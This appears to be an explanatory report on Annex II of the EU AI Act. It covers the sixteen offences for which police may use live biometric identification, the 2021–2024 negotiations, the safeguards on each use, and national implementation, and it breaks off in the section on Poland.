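# Annex II of the EU AI Act: the sixteen offences for which police may use real-time biometric identification

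## The ban on live identification by police and the exception for sixteen offences

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules set conditions for selling and using AI systems, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The last item on that list, point (h), forbids police to use systems that recognise people by their faces or other bodily traits as they move through public places. The ban has three exceptions. One covers people suspected or convicted of a serious crime, and Annex II lists the qualifying crimes in sixteen entries.

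A camera that compares faces with a police database has to scan everyone who passes, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police. The legislators gave this as a reason for the ban in recital 32, one of the explanatory paragraphs that open the Act (reproduced beside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Prohibited AI practices*). They wrote that such systems can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from attending demonstrations. They added that errors may fall unevenly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability, and that live use leaves little chance to check a match.

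### What counts as live identification

"Live identification" here means what the Act calls real-time remote biometric identification. *Article 3* of the Act defines the terms, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained them with examples in February 2025 in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

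*Biometric identification* is the automated recognition of human features to establish who someone is, by comparing that person's data with the data of people in a database. These features include the face, voice, gait, body shape and odour. A police database might contain photographs of suspects.

Identification is *remote* when the people being identified take no active part in it, typically because the system works at a distance. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station identify people remotely, but a gate that opens when a passenger walks up and shows their face in place of a ticket does not. In the European Commission's reading, people take an active part only if they consciously step in front of the device, so a sign warning of cameras is not enough. An officer's body camera that can recognise faces also counts as remote if the officer films a crowd of demonstrators without targeting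 anyone in particular.

The ban does not cover verification, which compares a person with one earlier record to check that they are who they claim to be. Examples include a phone unlocking for its owner and an airport e-gate matching a traveller with their passport photograph. Recital 17, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that such checks are excluded because they are likely to have a minor effect on fundamental rights.

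*Real-time* means that capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. The definition also covers short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute before they run the search. The Act does not set a number of minutes, but the European Commission suggests that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. In the Commission's example of a concert, screening visitors as they enter is live identification. If an incident occurs and police run the recording through the same software after the concert, that is after-the-fact identification, which the Act permits but classes as high-risk and subjects to conditions in Article 26(10). Some situations remain unclear. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may fall under the ban, depending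 on the circumstances.

A *publicly accessible space* is any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, whoever owns it and whether or not they need a ticket. Shops, stadiums, trains, parks and streets all qualify. Prisons, border checkpoints and workplaces that admit only staff do not, and neither do websites, because they are not physical places. Sometimes only part of a building qualifies, such as the halls of an airport but not its passport control.

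*Law enforcement* covers the prevention, investigation, detection and prosecution of crimes, the execution of sentences and the protection of public security. Whether the ban applies depends on the purpose, so it covers a transport company that runs the cameras on police instructions but not a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own account. When organisations process biometric data for other purposes, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies instead.

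### The ban and its three exceptions

Point (h) applies only when all of these elements are present, and it bans only the *use* of a system. A manufacturer may still sell one, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Bundesnetzagentur gives the example of police putting mobile cameras with facial recognition in a shopping mall to pick out wanted people as a typical breach. Ordinary identity checks stay lawful, and under recital 33 officers may still consult a database when a person in front of them cannot or will not prove their identity.

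Police may use live identification only where it is strictly necessary for one of three objectives. The first is the search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing persons. In an example from the European Commission, a kidnapper is moving a child by car, and police could use live identification to look for the child within a defined area and for a defined time.

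The second objective is to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable. General unease about terrorism is not enough. The guidelines give the example of a man running through a park with a knife, shouting extremist slogans and looking for people to attack. An attack on a power plant or water supply can also qualify if the loss of supply would put lives or physical safety in imminent danger.

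The third exception applies after a crime has been committed. It lets police locate or identify a suspect in order to investigate or prosecute, or find a convicted person in order to carry out the sentence. The European Commission interprets "suspect" to mean someone whom there are serious grounds to believe committed the offence, and investigators must already have gathered sufficient evidence of their involvement. The same requirements apply to accomplices. "Locating" can include following someone from camera to camera, for instance to see which way they flee.

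Only this third exception uses Annex II, although some crimes appear in more than one exception. Police who search for a kidnapped child rely on the first exception and need not consult the list. If they search for the kidnapper after the child is safe, they rely on the third, and both the list and its sentencing rule apply. Similarly, police rely on the second exception to stop a terrorist attack and on the third to find the attacker afterwards.

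### The sixteen offences and the two tests

The official text, in the European Commission's *Annex II*, does not number the offences. This report uses the numbering from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex II*, an unofficial edition, and slightly simplifies the wording.

| No. | Listed offence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Terrorism |
| 2 | Human trafficking |
| 3 | Sexual exploitation of children, and child pornography |
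| 4 | Illegal trafficking in narcotics or psychotropic substances |
| 5 | Illegal trafficking in weapons, ammunition or explosives |
| 6 | Murder, and grievous bodily injury |
| 7 | Illegal trade in human organs or tissue |
| 8 | Illegal trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials |
| 9 | Kidnapping, unlawful restraint or the taking of hostages |
| 10 | Crimes that the International Criminal Court can try, such as genocide and war crimes |
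| 11 | Unlawful seizure of aircraft or ships |
| 12 | Rape |
| 13 | Environmental crime |
| 14 | Robbery, if organised or armed |
| 15 | Sabotage |
| 16 | Taking part in a criminal organisation involved in any of offences 1 to 15 |

The legislators drew the sixteen offences from the 32 on the EU's arrest warrant list. Some entries are much more precise than others. Rape and murder appear in every penal code under roughly those names, whereas "environmental crime" and "sabotage" could each cover a wide range of conduct. The Annex defines none of the offences. Under Recital 33 of the Act, their definitions come from the law of the member state concerned.

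The third exception covers an offence only if it is on the list and the member state concerned punishes it with a custodial sentence or detention order whose maximum is at least four years. This four-year threshold applies to the longest sentence a court could impose under the statute, not to the usual sentence or the one a particular offender received. Recital 33 presents the threshold as a check on seriousness, since a broad label such as "environmental crime" could otherwise include minor breaches.

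Suppose police have good evidence that a man held up a jewellery shop with a pistol, and they expect him to pass through the main railway station. Armed robbery is number 14 on the list, so the offence passes the first test. If the maximum sentence for armed robbery under the national penal code is ten years, it also passes the second. If the man has absconded after a court convicted him and sentenced him to three years, the offence still passes, because the statutory maximum is still ten.

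If the man had instead slipped a watch into his pocket and left, with no weapon and no gang behind him, the offence would be theft. Theft is not on the list, so it fails the first test however severely national law punishes it. The European Commission gives nearly the same example, saying that police may not use live identification to compare a shoplifter's face with criminal databases. A listed offence with a maximum sentence of three years would pass the first test but fail the second. Cases are harder when national definitions do not match the sixteen labels, or when one crime has minor and aggravated forms with different maximum sentences.

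Even when both tests are met, police may use live identification only if it is strictly necessary, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve it beforehand.

### Why police also need a national law

Article 5(5) lets each member state decide whether to permit live identification by police, who may not use it without a national law. That law must set detailed rules on how police request and use permission. It must also specify which of the three objectives it covers and, for the third, which of the listed offences. A parliament could therefore allow only searches for missing children, or include murder and terrorism but leave out sabotage. The law may be stricter than the Act, but it may not add offences to the sixteen listed.

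Where no such law exists, police cannot use any of the three exceptions. The European Commission says this explicitly in its guidelines, and the Bundesnetzagentur says the same for Germany. Police then cannot use live identification to find the armed robber at the railway station, even though his offence passes both tests. Annex II is best read as an outer limit on what national parliaments may allow.

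### Dates, Ireland and Denmark, and changes to the list

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Act gave nobody the means to enforce it until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, published in May 2026, noted that member states were still designating the authorities responsible.

Long-standing protocols exempt Ireland and Denmark from parts of EU law on policing and criminal justice, including some of the Act's police rules. Those rules are based on Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which concerns data protection. Under recital 40, point (h) and its safeguards do not bind Ireland where Ireland is also outside the underlying EU rules on police or judicial cooperation. Recital 41 exempts Denmark from the same provisions when its authorities process personal data for police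 and criminal justice work. Annex II therefore does not limit what the Danish parliament may allow its police to do, although Danish law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify its application, but left point (h), the biometric definitions and Annex II unchanged. It added two bans to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk biometric systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay affects after-the-fact identification more than live identification, because the postponed duties include the conditions in Article 26(10), while the ban on live identification remains in force.

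Changing the list of sixteen offences would take another amending law like the Omnibus. The Commission can update some parts of the Act on its own, including the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The European Union's updated list of these powers includes none over Article 5 or Annex II. To add fraud or remove sabotage, for example, the Commission would therefore have to propose a law, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it. This need not be slow, since the Omnibus went from proposal to adoption in under eight months.

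The Commission must also assess every year whether the bans in Article 5 need changing. For the first review, most of the member states present at a consultation in May 2025 saw no need for amendments, and nine confirmed this in writing. This is weak evidence that they are content with the list, because the ban was only three months old and the governments told the Commission that they had little practical experience with it.

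## How the list was negotiated, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on a text. Their initial positions on live identification differed widely, and the set of crimes in the third exception changed with almost every draft.

| Text | Offences covered | Maximum sentence must be at least |
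|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | All 32 on the arrest warrant list | 3 years |
| Council position, December 2022 | All 32, plus other offences under national law | 3 years for the 32, 5 years for the others |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | None (full ban) | – |
| Compromise under discussion, November 2023 | A short list, about nine | 5 years |
| Council text in the trilogue, December 2023 | 19 | 4 years |
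| Final Act, 2024 | 16 | 4 years |

### Three opening positions

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 already contained a ban with three exceptions, as the Act does now. Under the third, police could look for a "perpetrator or suspect" of any offence on the arrest warrant list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years under national law.

Both the list and the threshold match the EU's 2002 framework decision on the European arrest warrant. Normally, a country that receives a warrant may check whether the act would also be a crime under its own law. It may not do so for the 32 listed offences if the country seeking the suspect punishes the offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The EU wrote the list to speed up the surrender of suspects, not to regulate the scanning of crowds, so it includes product piracy and the illegal trade in growth hormones.

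Governments wanted to give the police more freedom. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, quotes a late 2021 progress report in which Slovenia, then chairing the Council, noted that the permitted objectives "have been extended". Portugal, the previous chair, had argued in a note that Statewatch also quotes that safeguards should be "in balance with" police's ability to use and develop AI.

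The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Its text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept all 32 offences and the three-year threshold, and added "other specific offences" that carried a maximum sentence of at least five years under national law. These did not have to come from any European list, so a country with a five-year maximum for burglary, which is not among the 32, could have allowed police to use real-time biometric identification for it.

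The Council also replaced "perpetrator or suspect" with "a natural person" whom police sought for an investigation, a prosecution or the execution of a sentence. That wording would arguably have let police use live identification to find a witness. The accompanying note described the changes as clarifying the objectives, but they plainly expanded the third exception.

There was some disagreement despite the unanimous vote. Before the talks with Parliament, Germany moved closer to the stricter position of Parliament's lead negotiators, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU’s AI Act, biometrics use*, which relied on an analysis by the news site Euractiv.

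Parliament's negotiators were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted their report by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The report deleted all three exceptions and the authorisation rules attached to them. It also deleted the words "for the purpose of law enforcement", so the ban would have covered shops and stadium operators as well as police. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported that the centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to restore the Commission's exceptions.

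Parliament also wanted to restrict after-the-fact identification. Police would have needed a court's permission to run recorded footage through a biometric identification system, and could have done so only for a serious crime under Article 83(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Those crimes are quite different from the list Parliament later accepted for live use. Article 83(1) names money laundering, corruption and computer crime, which Annex II omits, but not murder or robbery, which Annex II includes.

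### The trade-off of November 2023

Four trilogues between June and October 2023 did not settle the question. In an October document, the Council of the EU postponed discussion of police and biometric uses to "a later stage", when negotiators would consider them together with the bans.

By November Parliament was seriously considering allowing some live identification in exchange for prohibitions. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, again relaying Euractiv, described a draft that allowed it for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least five years. The crimes were terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and hostage-taking, trafficking in people, drugs and weapons, child sexual exploitation, and offences that the International Criminal Court can try.

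In return, the Act would ban three other practices. Companies and authorities could no longer build face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. They could not use biometric software to infer private matters such as sexuality or voting behaviour, and they could not use emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

This draft was stricter than the final Act on both the list of offences and the threshold. As reported, it omitted seven of the final sixteen offences: the organ trade, nuclear trafficking, the seizure of aircraft or ships, environmental crime, robbery, sabotage and participation in a criminal organisation.

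### The trilogue of 6 to 8 December 2023

The final trilogue opened on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators spent 22 hours on other matters, mainly the rules for general-purpose AI models, and took up the bans and police powers on Friday. That day, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that Parliament still wanted a ban on remote biometric identification, while the Council wanted to concede as little as possible on security.

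*The Member States' Wish List*, an article by Henning on the German news site netzpolitik.org, made public a text that the Council presented during these talks. The text, headed "Prohibitions – final deal", proposed 19 offences with a four-year threshold and described them as a reduction from the arrest warrant list. It left out 13 of the 32 offences on that list, including fraud and corruption, but kept computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. According to a note in the text, the section on live identification drew on discussions with both sides, so it was probably closer to a draft compromise than to a list of the governments' wishes.

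The governments also wanted to let authorities sort people biometrically by race, religion or political opinion where the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. For after-the-fact identification, they wanted authorities to have to notify regulators but not to need court authorisation.

Parliament's side was divided. According to Henning, who drew on Euractiv, Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Spain was chairing the Council and had an interest in announcing a deal. Benifei opposed the demands. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a counter-offer with more bans.

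Parliament and the governments reached a deal shortly before midnight on Friday. Parliament gave up the full ban on live identification and the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards. In exchange, it obtained a ban on indiscriminate collection of facial images and limited bans on biometric sorting by sensitive traits and on predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime. The governments also accepted an authorisation requirement for after-the-fact identification and safeguards for each live use.

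Agence Europe judged that the Council had the upper hand on security, while Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on general-purpose models. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note of 26 January, also suggests that the Council did well on security. In it, Belgium's presidency told the governments' ambassadors that the bans matched the negotiating mandate they had approved before the final trilogue. But the presidency wanted the ambassadors to endorse the deal, so it had reason to stress how little they had conceded, and the mandate already contained several bans that Parliament had asked for.

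Early descriptions made the list sound narrower than it was. Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* referred to "a strictly defined list of crimes". *AI Act*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, referred to people suspected of "the most serious crimes". The list is closed, but "the most serious" describes murder and genocide much better than an environmental offence with a maximum sentence of four years. Outsiders could not easily check these descriptions at first. Mitka, a legal scholar, criticised the lack of transparency in the final negotiation and noted that neither the agreement nor the final text was public when Mitka's article was submitted.

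### Final drafting and adoption

The January note lists the sixteen offences in their final form, under the heading "Annex IIa". It omits computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, which were in the Council's December text. The presidency wrote that the December deal had settled all political issues and that the work in January aligned the recitals with the articles. Negotiators therefore probably removed the three offences during the trilogue itself, although the documents do not show who asked for this.

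The final wording also removed the loophole that the Council had introduced in 2022. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the exception covers "a person suspected of having committed a criminal offence", so police cannot use it to look for a witness.

On 2 February 2024 the Council promised by letter to approve the text if Parliament adopted it unchanged, according to the European Union's record of Parliament's resolution. Parliament did so on 13 March, and the Council gave its final approval in May. Annex IIa became Annex II, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

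### What the legislators left out

Annex II keeps exactly half of the arrest warrant list. The sixteen missing offences are:

- corruption, fraud, swindling, money laundering, counterfeiting currency and forging means of payment;
- product piracy, forging administrative documents, and trafficking in stolen vehicles, cultural goods or growth hormones;
- computer crime;
- facilitating unauthorised entry and residence;
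- racism and xenophobia;
- racketeering and extortion;
- arson.

The legislators also narrowed one of the offences they kept. The arrest warrant list covers participation in any criminal organisation, whereas Annex II requires the organisation to be involved in at least one of the other fifteen offences. A gang involved only in fraud or stolen cars therefore does not qualify. The legislators removed the reference to trafficking in endangered species from "environmental crime", but this was only an example, so its removal probably does not change the scope.

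Recital 33 gives the official reason for the selection. Live identification would be necessary and proportionate "to highly varying degrees" for different offences, which also differ in the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm. This reasoning comes almost word for word from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which kept all 32 offences. The Commission used it only to acknowledge that live identification would be easier to justify for some offences than for others. The legislators reused it for a list half as long without saying how they had applied it to any particular offence.

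It does explain some of the omissions. Investigators usually pursue fraud, money laundering and forgery through accounts and documents, and a computer criminal may never come near the victim. Offences of racism and xenophobia often consist of speech, so cameras searching for suspects could end up at demonstrations and deter people from attending, a risk noted in recital 32. But a camera in a railway station is as useful for finding a convicted fraudster on the run as for finding a robber, so the case for leaving out fraud has to rest on its lesser harm.

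The omission of arson and extortion is harder to explain. An arsonist acts in a physical place, may kill people and may flee on foot, yet the list includes sabotage and not arson. Extortion can be as violent as robbery. Environmental crime is on the list, although much of it takes place inside companies, where investigators need permits and waste records more than they need to identify people in public. The final selection looks more like the result of bargaining than of a consistent test. The omissions may matter less than they appear to, because a prosecutor may be able to treat a fatal arson as murder, depending on national law.

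### Whether to have any exception at all

Supporters of a full ban objected to any list of exceptions, however short. They argued that finding one person means scanning every passer-by. In its 2023 amendments, Parliament added that the technology gives its operator "a position of uncontrollable power".

Governments did not dispute that the cameras scan everyone. They argued, in language written into the recitals, that a substantial public interest can outweigh the intrusion if police limit each use to a particular target, place and period. With these limits, the cameras scan fewer bystanders, but they still scan some. Whether finding a murderer justifies this is a question of values, and people who accept it for murder need not accept it for environmental crime. Governments tend to cite emergencies, such as an abducted child or an imminent attack, which support the first two exceptions better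 than the third, because the third applies once the crime is over. To justify the third, governments have to rely on the interest in bringing offenders to justice and on the danger that they will reoffend.

Critics also expect equipment, once installed, to attract further uses. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, wrote after the December deal that the exceptions "create a path" to discriminatory use and mass surveillance (EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023)). The governments replied that the list is exhaustive, that each country must pass its own law, and that each use needs authorisation. The negotiations give the critics some support, because the Council tried to extend the exception to further national offences before the first version had become law. But a full ban on live use alone would not have kept the equipment out of public places, because police can run recordings from the same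 cameras through similar software afterwards. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for a package like Parliament's, which restricted both live and later use.

The remaining argument is about errors. In EDRi's *Civil society statement*, issued before the final trilogue, organisations calling for a full ban argued that police AI disproportionately targets communities that are already marginalised. The governments accepted in the recitals that inaccurate systems can discriminate, and responded with a rule that no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest solely on the system's output. This protects people better from a wrongful charge than from a wrongful stop, because an officer may well approach someone before anyone has properly checked the match. But unequal error is a weaker reason for a permanent ban than the other two arguments. More accurate systems would reduce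 it, but they would still scan bystanders and might make wider use more tempting.

Not all scholars favoured a ban. Gikay (2022), a lecturer in AI and law at Brunel University, opposed one while legislators were still considering the proposal.

EDRi acknowledged that the final conditions were narrower than governments had wanted, but called the package on biometric surveillance "at best lukewarm" and objected that the EU had taken its first steps to "legalise live public facial recognition". Police still need a national law to use it, though, and the recitals state that the Act is not meant to supply the legal basis for processing personal data. Governments gained an EU-approved model for such a law. AlgorithmWatch, another campaign group, credited Parliament with adding key safeguards but blamed the member states for leaving people unprotected where they most needed protection. Zulehner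 (2024) considered the Act a substantive framework overall, but found the ban less strict than it first appears because of its limited scope and broad exemptions.

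## The safeguards on each use

Even when an offence is listed and national law covers it, police must satisfy Article 5(2) to 5(7) each time they use live identification. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the text of these paragraphs, and the European Commission's guidelines explain the terms.

In an invented murder case, detectives have strong evidence that Martin Keller stabbed a colleague to death. An informant has told them that Keller will leave the city by train on Friday afternoon. National law allows live identification for murder, and the detectives want to run it on the cameras at the main railway station.

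### Necessity and proportionality

The detectives must first show that they need the system. Under Article 5(2), they weigh the harm that not using it would cause against the consequences for everyone it affects, considering how serious, likely and widespread each would be. In the European Commission's view, they must also ask whether a less intrusive method would work. If they know which train Keller has booked, a few officers with his photograph could wait on the platform, and live identification would be hard to justify. They have a better case if they know only the station and the afternoon.

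Police must also weigh the effects on the people scanned, who are mostly passengers. The Commission wants police to consider how many people they will scan and who they are, including children and vulnerable people. It rejects police using street cameras for general security, crime prevention or overcrowding, because the cameras would monitor everyone with no time limit.

### A specific target

Police may use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". They therefore need a reason to look for a particular person in a particular place. The Commission gives an example in which police unlawfully scan the entrances to a city festival for anyone wanted for drug trafficking, hoping that some will turn up. The scan may be lawful if they have a photograph of one wanted trafficker and reason to believe that he will attend. The detectives can therefore search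 the station for Keller, but they cannot add every other murder suspect in the country in case one passes through.

The wording of this rule fits badly with the exception it limits. The exception allows the "localisation or identification" of a suspect, but confirming someone's identity suggests that police already know who the person is. Taken literally, Article 5(2) would rule out a search for a killer whose name police do not know. It might even rule out the search for Keller, since the detectives want to find him, not check who he is.

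The Commission replies that "confirm" is an extra safeguard against indiscriminate scanning. On its reading, the search must be targeted, but police need not know the person's name, and confirming an identity can include finding out where the person is. This reading is better than the literal one, under which the exception would permit almost nothing.

It also makes the limit less strict than its wording suggests. If police know that a terrorist group is planning an attack but not which member will carry it out, the Commission would let them load the biometric data of the group's members. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, treats terrorist attacks as the only exception to a single-target rule.

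In another of the Commission's examples, police looking for a burglar make a composite picture from witness descriptions, then take photographs of several people who resemble it from a custody database. The Commission rejects the search because burglary is not on the Annex II list, but does not object to using the lookalikes' photographs. If the same method were acceptable for murder, police could scan a station for several people who had nothing to do with the crime. A court could reasonably decide that none of them is a "specifically targeted individual".

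### Limits of time, place and persons

The search must also be limited in place and time. According to the Commission, the area should be clearly defined and should not normally cover a whole city. The period cannot be indefinite, although police may ask to extend it. Under Recital 34, the database must also suit the particular case. The detectives might ask to search for Keller alone, in the main station, from noon until the last train on Friday.

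In the Commission's example, an attack on a Christmas market kills twelve people, and police may use real-time biometric identification to search for the attacker at the nearest station and at the destinations of trains that have just left. If one of those destinations is across a border, the original authorisation does not apply there. Article 5(3) requires authorisation from the member state where the use takes place, and that state must have its own national law allowing it.

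### The impact assessment and the register

Two further requirements concern the system more than the case, so a well-prepared force will have met them before the murder. One is the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The police must carry it out themselves, although a supplier or contractor may have to provide information. In the Commission's provisional guidance, the assessment covers:

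- the purpose of the system, how it works, its legal basis and the source of the photographs in the database;
- how long and how often police expect to use it;
- the people it affects, including passers-by and others in the database;
- the risks to their rights, with the system's accuracy and any less intrusive alternatives;
- how staff will check the results;
- what happens when something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

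Police must already assess data protection risks under other EU law. The new assessment is broader and covers, for example, whether cameras near a square would discourage people from demonstrating there.

Article 27 belongs to the rules for high-risk systems, most of which the Digital Omnibus postponed to December 2027. Police should still have to complete the assessment, because Article 5(2) separately makes it a condition of live identification. The Commission took that view of the original delay before the high-risk rules applied, and the same reasoning applies to the longer delay. But police forces have had little help with the assessment. When the Future of Privacy Forum wrote its analysis, the Commission had still not published the template it had promised.

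Police must also register the system in the EU database of high-risk systems under Article 49. Police systems go into a secure, non-public section that holds only limited information, so residents cannot use the database to find out whether their local force has a live identification system.

Police need a court's permission each time they use real-time biometric identification, but not to install the cameras. In the Commission's example, a force may fit a main station with cameras that can recognise faces if the system meets the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

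### Who may authorise a search

The detectives now send a reasoned request to a court or an independent administrative authority. That body may approve the search only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that the search is necessary, proportionate and strictly limited. In Keller's case, the request would set out the evidence against him, the informant's tip, the hours of the search and the cameras to be used, and explain why officers on the platforms would not be enough. The exact contents of the request depend on national law. The Commission suggests that national law could also set a minimum accuracy for the software and a limit on how long police keep the data.

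The police first assess necessity and proportionality in general terms, and an outside authority then assesses them for the particular case. The outside check is useful only if the authority is independent, and its decision must be binding on the police, not advisory.

Some legal systems treat prosecutors as judicial authorities, but in the Commission's view a prosecutor involved in the investigation is not independent enough to authorise the use. The same applies to an investigating judge who supervises the police work in question. The Commission cites *Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), a 2021 ruling on whether an Estonian prosecutor could authorise access to phone data. The EU's Court of Justice required neutrality and held that a prosecutor involved in the investigation was not neutral. The Commission also cites *Commission v Poland* (C-530/16), a 2018 railway safety case in which the Court described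 independence as freedom from instructions or pressure.

On this reading, a judge with no part in the Keller investigation could approve the search, but the prosecutor in charge of it or an investigating judge who directs it could not. The Commission writes only that similar considerations "may apply", so a government could still try to give the task to a prosecutor from outside the case. That would be risky, because the prosecution service may later have to bring the charges.

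### Emergencies and the 24-hour rule

Suppose police get a tip that a person they are seeking will leave on a train in twenty minutes. They may start using real-time biometric identification without permission, but they must request permission without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. Recital 35 limits this exception to cases where it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to obtain permission first. Police must keep the use to the absolute minimum and explain why they did not apply earlier.

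The Commission reads the 24 hours as generally starting when police switch the system on and it makes its first comparison. Police should give the authority the system's logs to prove the time. They may also postpone registration, and the Commission suggests that 24 hours might be a reasonable delay after a live shooting. The impact assessment cannot wait, because Article 5(2) has no emergency exception for it. A force that has never done one cannot use the system, even in an emergency such as Keller's train.

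If the authority refuses, police must stop at once and delete the data, including any matches. They must also delete any watchlist they built for the search, but they may keep a database they lawfully hold for other purposes. If they challenge the refusal, a trustee may hold the data until the final decision.

The rule is less clear for the station's ordinary recordings. The Commission wants police to delete all images collected during the unlawful use, but Recital 35 exempts material acquired lawfully under another law. That exemption would arguably cover the railway company's own security footage, which police might then apply to search after the fact.

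The emergency route could become the normal one. Police seldom know a day ahead where a fugitive will be, so they could describe many station searches as urgent. Article 5 also sets no deadline for the authority's decision, although national law may do so. A search for Keller might last half an hour, so the cameras would be off and Keller might be in custody by the time a judge refused authorisation. Police would still have to delete the data, but Article 5 contains no rule on whether the arrest stands.

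The exception applies only if permission was impossible to obtain, so fast-moving events alone are not enough. Police would rarely meet this test where a judge is on call and can decide by telephone in ten minutes. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the exception as extremely limited, which fairly reflects the wording. But Article 5 does not oblige a country to keep a judge on call, and in a country without one, permission could be impossible to obtain every evening and weekend.

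### Acting on a match

Suppose the system identifies a man on platform 6 as Keller. Under Article 5(3), police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on him based solely on that result. This rule guards against false matches. If 50,000 people pass the cameras and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will produce about five false alerts, and at most one of the people flagged can be Keller. In the Commission's example of a breach, police arrest and imprison someone because of a match, without further checks. They could have checked, for instance, whether the person was somewhere else at the time.

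Article 14(5), one of the high-risk rules, is stricter. It requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before police take any "action or decision" based on it. This would cover a brief stop on the platform, which may have no legal effect and so fall outside Article 5(3). But EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate, and the rule does not apply before December 2027. Until then, Keller's lookalike may have only Article 5(3) to rely on, unless national law adds more.

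Even two officers can make the same mistake if both expect the software to be right. The Commission repeats a warning from the EU's data protection authorities that time pressure and career worries can lead staff to accept results uncritically. Officers are likely to face both pressures when a murder suspect is about to leave by train.

### Notices and annual reports

After the search, police must notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, and the national data protection authority. A country may give both jobs to the same body. The authorities then report to the Commission every year, separately or together. Their reports must include how many requests for authorisation were decided and what the results were. The Commission must publish its own annual report with aggregated figures from these reports.

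As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have published a report on live identification. Its review of May 2026 is a different document. The lack of a report does not show that police have not used live identification, because many countries were slow to appoint the authorities that are supposed to supply the figures.

When the reports appear, they will leave out "sensitive operational data", which the Act defines as police information whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The notices to the two authorities need not contain it either. In the Commission's view, this could keep the locations and cameras used in current and past investigations out of the published reports. Readers might learn, for example, that courts approved forty searches and refused three, but not whether police scanned one platform or a whole district.

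Some secrecy is justified. If police announced which stations they were watching, suspects could avoid them. The authority that approves a search also sees the details that the public does not. These reasons are much stronger during an investigation than years after a conviction. They also do not explain why Article 5 does not expressly require reporting of harmless totals, such as the number of people scanned, the number of false matches or the share of searches that began as emergencies. The Commission could ask for these in its reporting template, and national law could require them. The guidelines already suggest a central register with a summary of each use.

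### Fines and other remedies

Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. These fines may have little effect on national police forces, because each member state decides whether, and to what extent, its public authorities can be fined. EU bodies can be fined in every case, but only up to €1.5 million. The EU's police agency, Europol, could therefore be fined for a search that would bring no fine for a national force in a member state that exempts its police.

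Regulators have little experience in this area. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, earlier data protection cases on comparable uses of biometric identification all involved private companies, notably the facial recognition firm Clearview AI.

Other remedies do not depend on fines. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Commission also considers that people affected by a banned practice can go straight to a national court and ask for an interim order to stop it. However, people may never know they were scanned, because Article 5 does not itself require police to tell them.

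## How national law decides which offences count: Poland, Sweden, Italy and Hungary

Annex II lists sixteen types of offence, but each member state's law determines which acts they cover. The same act can therefore qualify in one country but not in another. Sweden's Penal Code has a general offence of sabotage, so cutting railway signalling cables there may fall under entry 15 (sabotage), if the maximum sentence is high enough. The Polish Criminal Code uses the word "sabotage" only once, in an article on espionage. Doing the same in Poland out of anger at the railway would probably not fit that entry, so police would need to find another that applied.

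### Poland: 37 articles for sixteen entries

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Law Enforcement Services*, Marciniak (2025) looked for the articles of Polish criminal law that correspond to the offences in Annex II and found 37 in the Criminal Code and four in a separate law on drugs. Human trafficking corresponds to one article and environmental crime to seven. Marciniak names no article for the organ trade.

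The total is approximate. Marciniak quotes the four-year threshold but does not compare it with the penalty in each article, so some of the 37 may not meet it.

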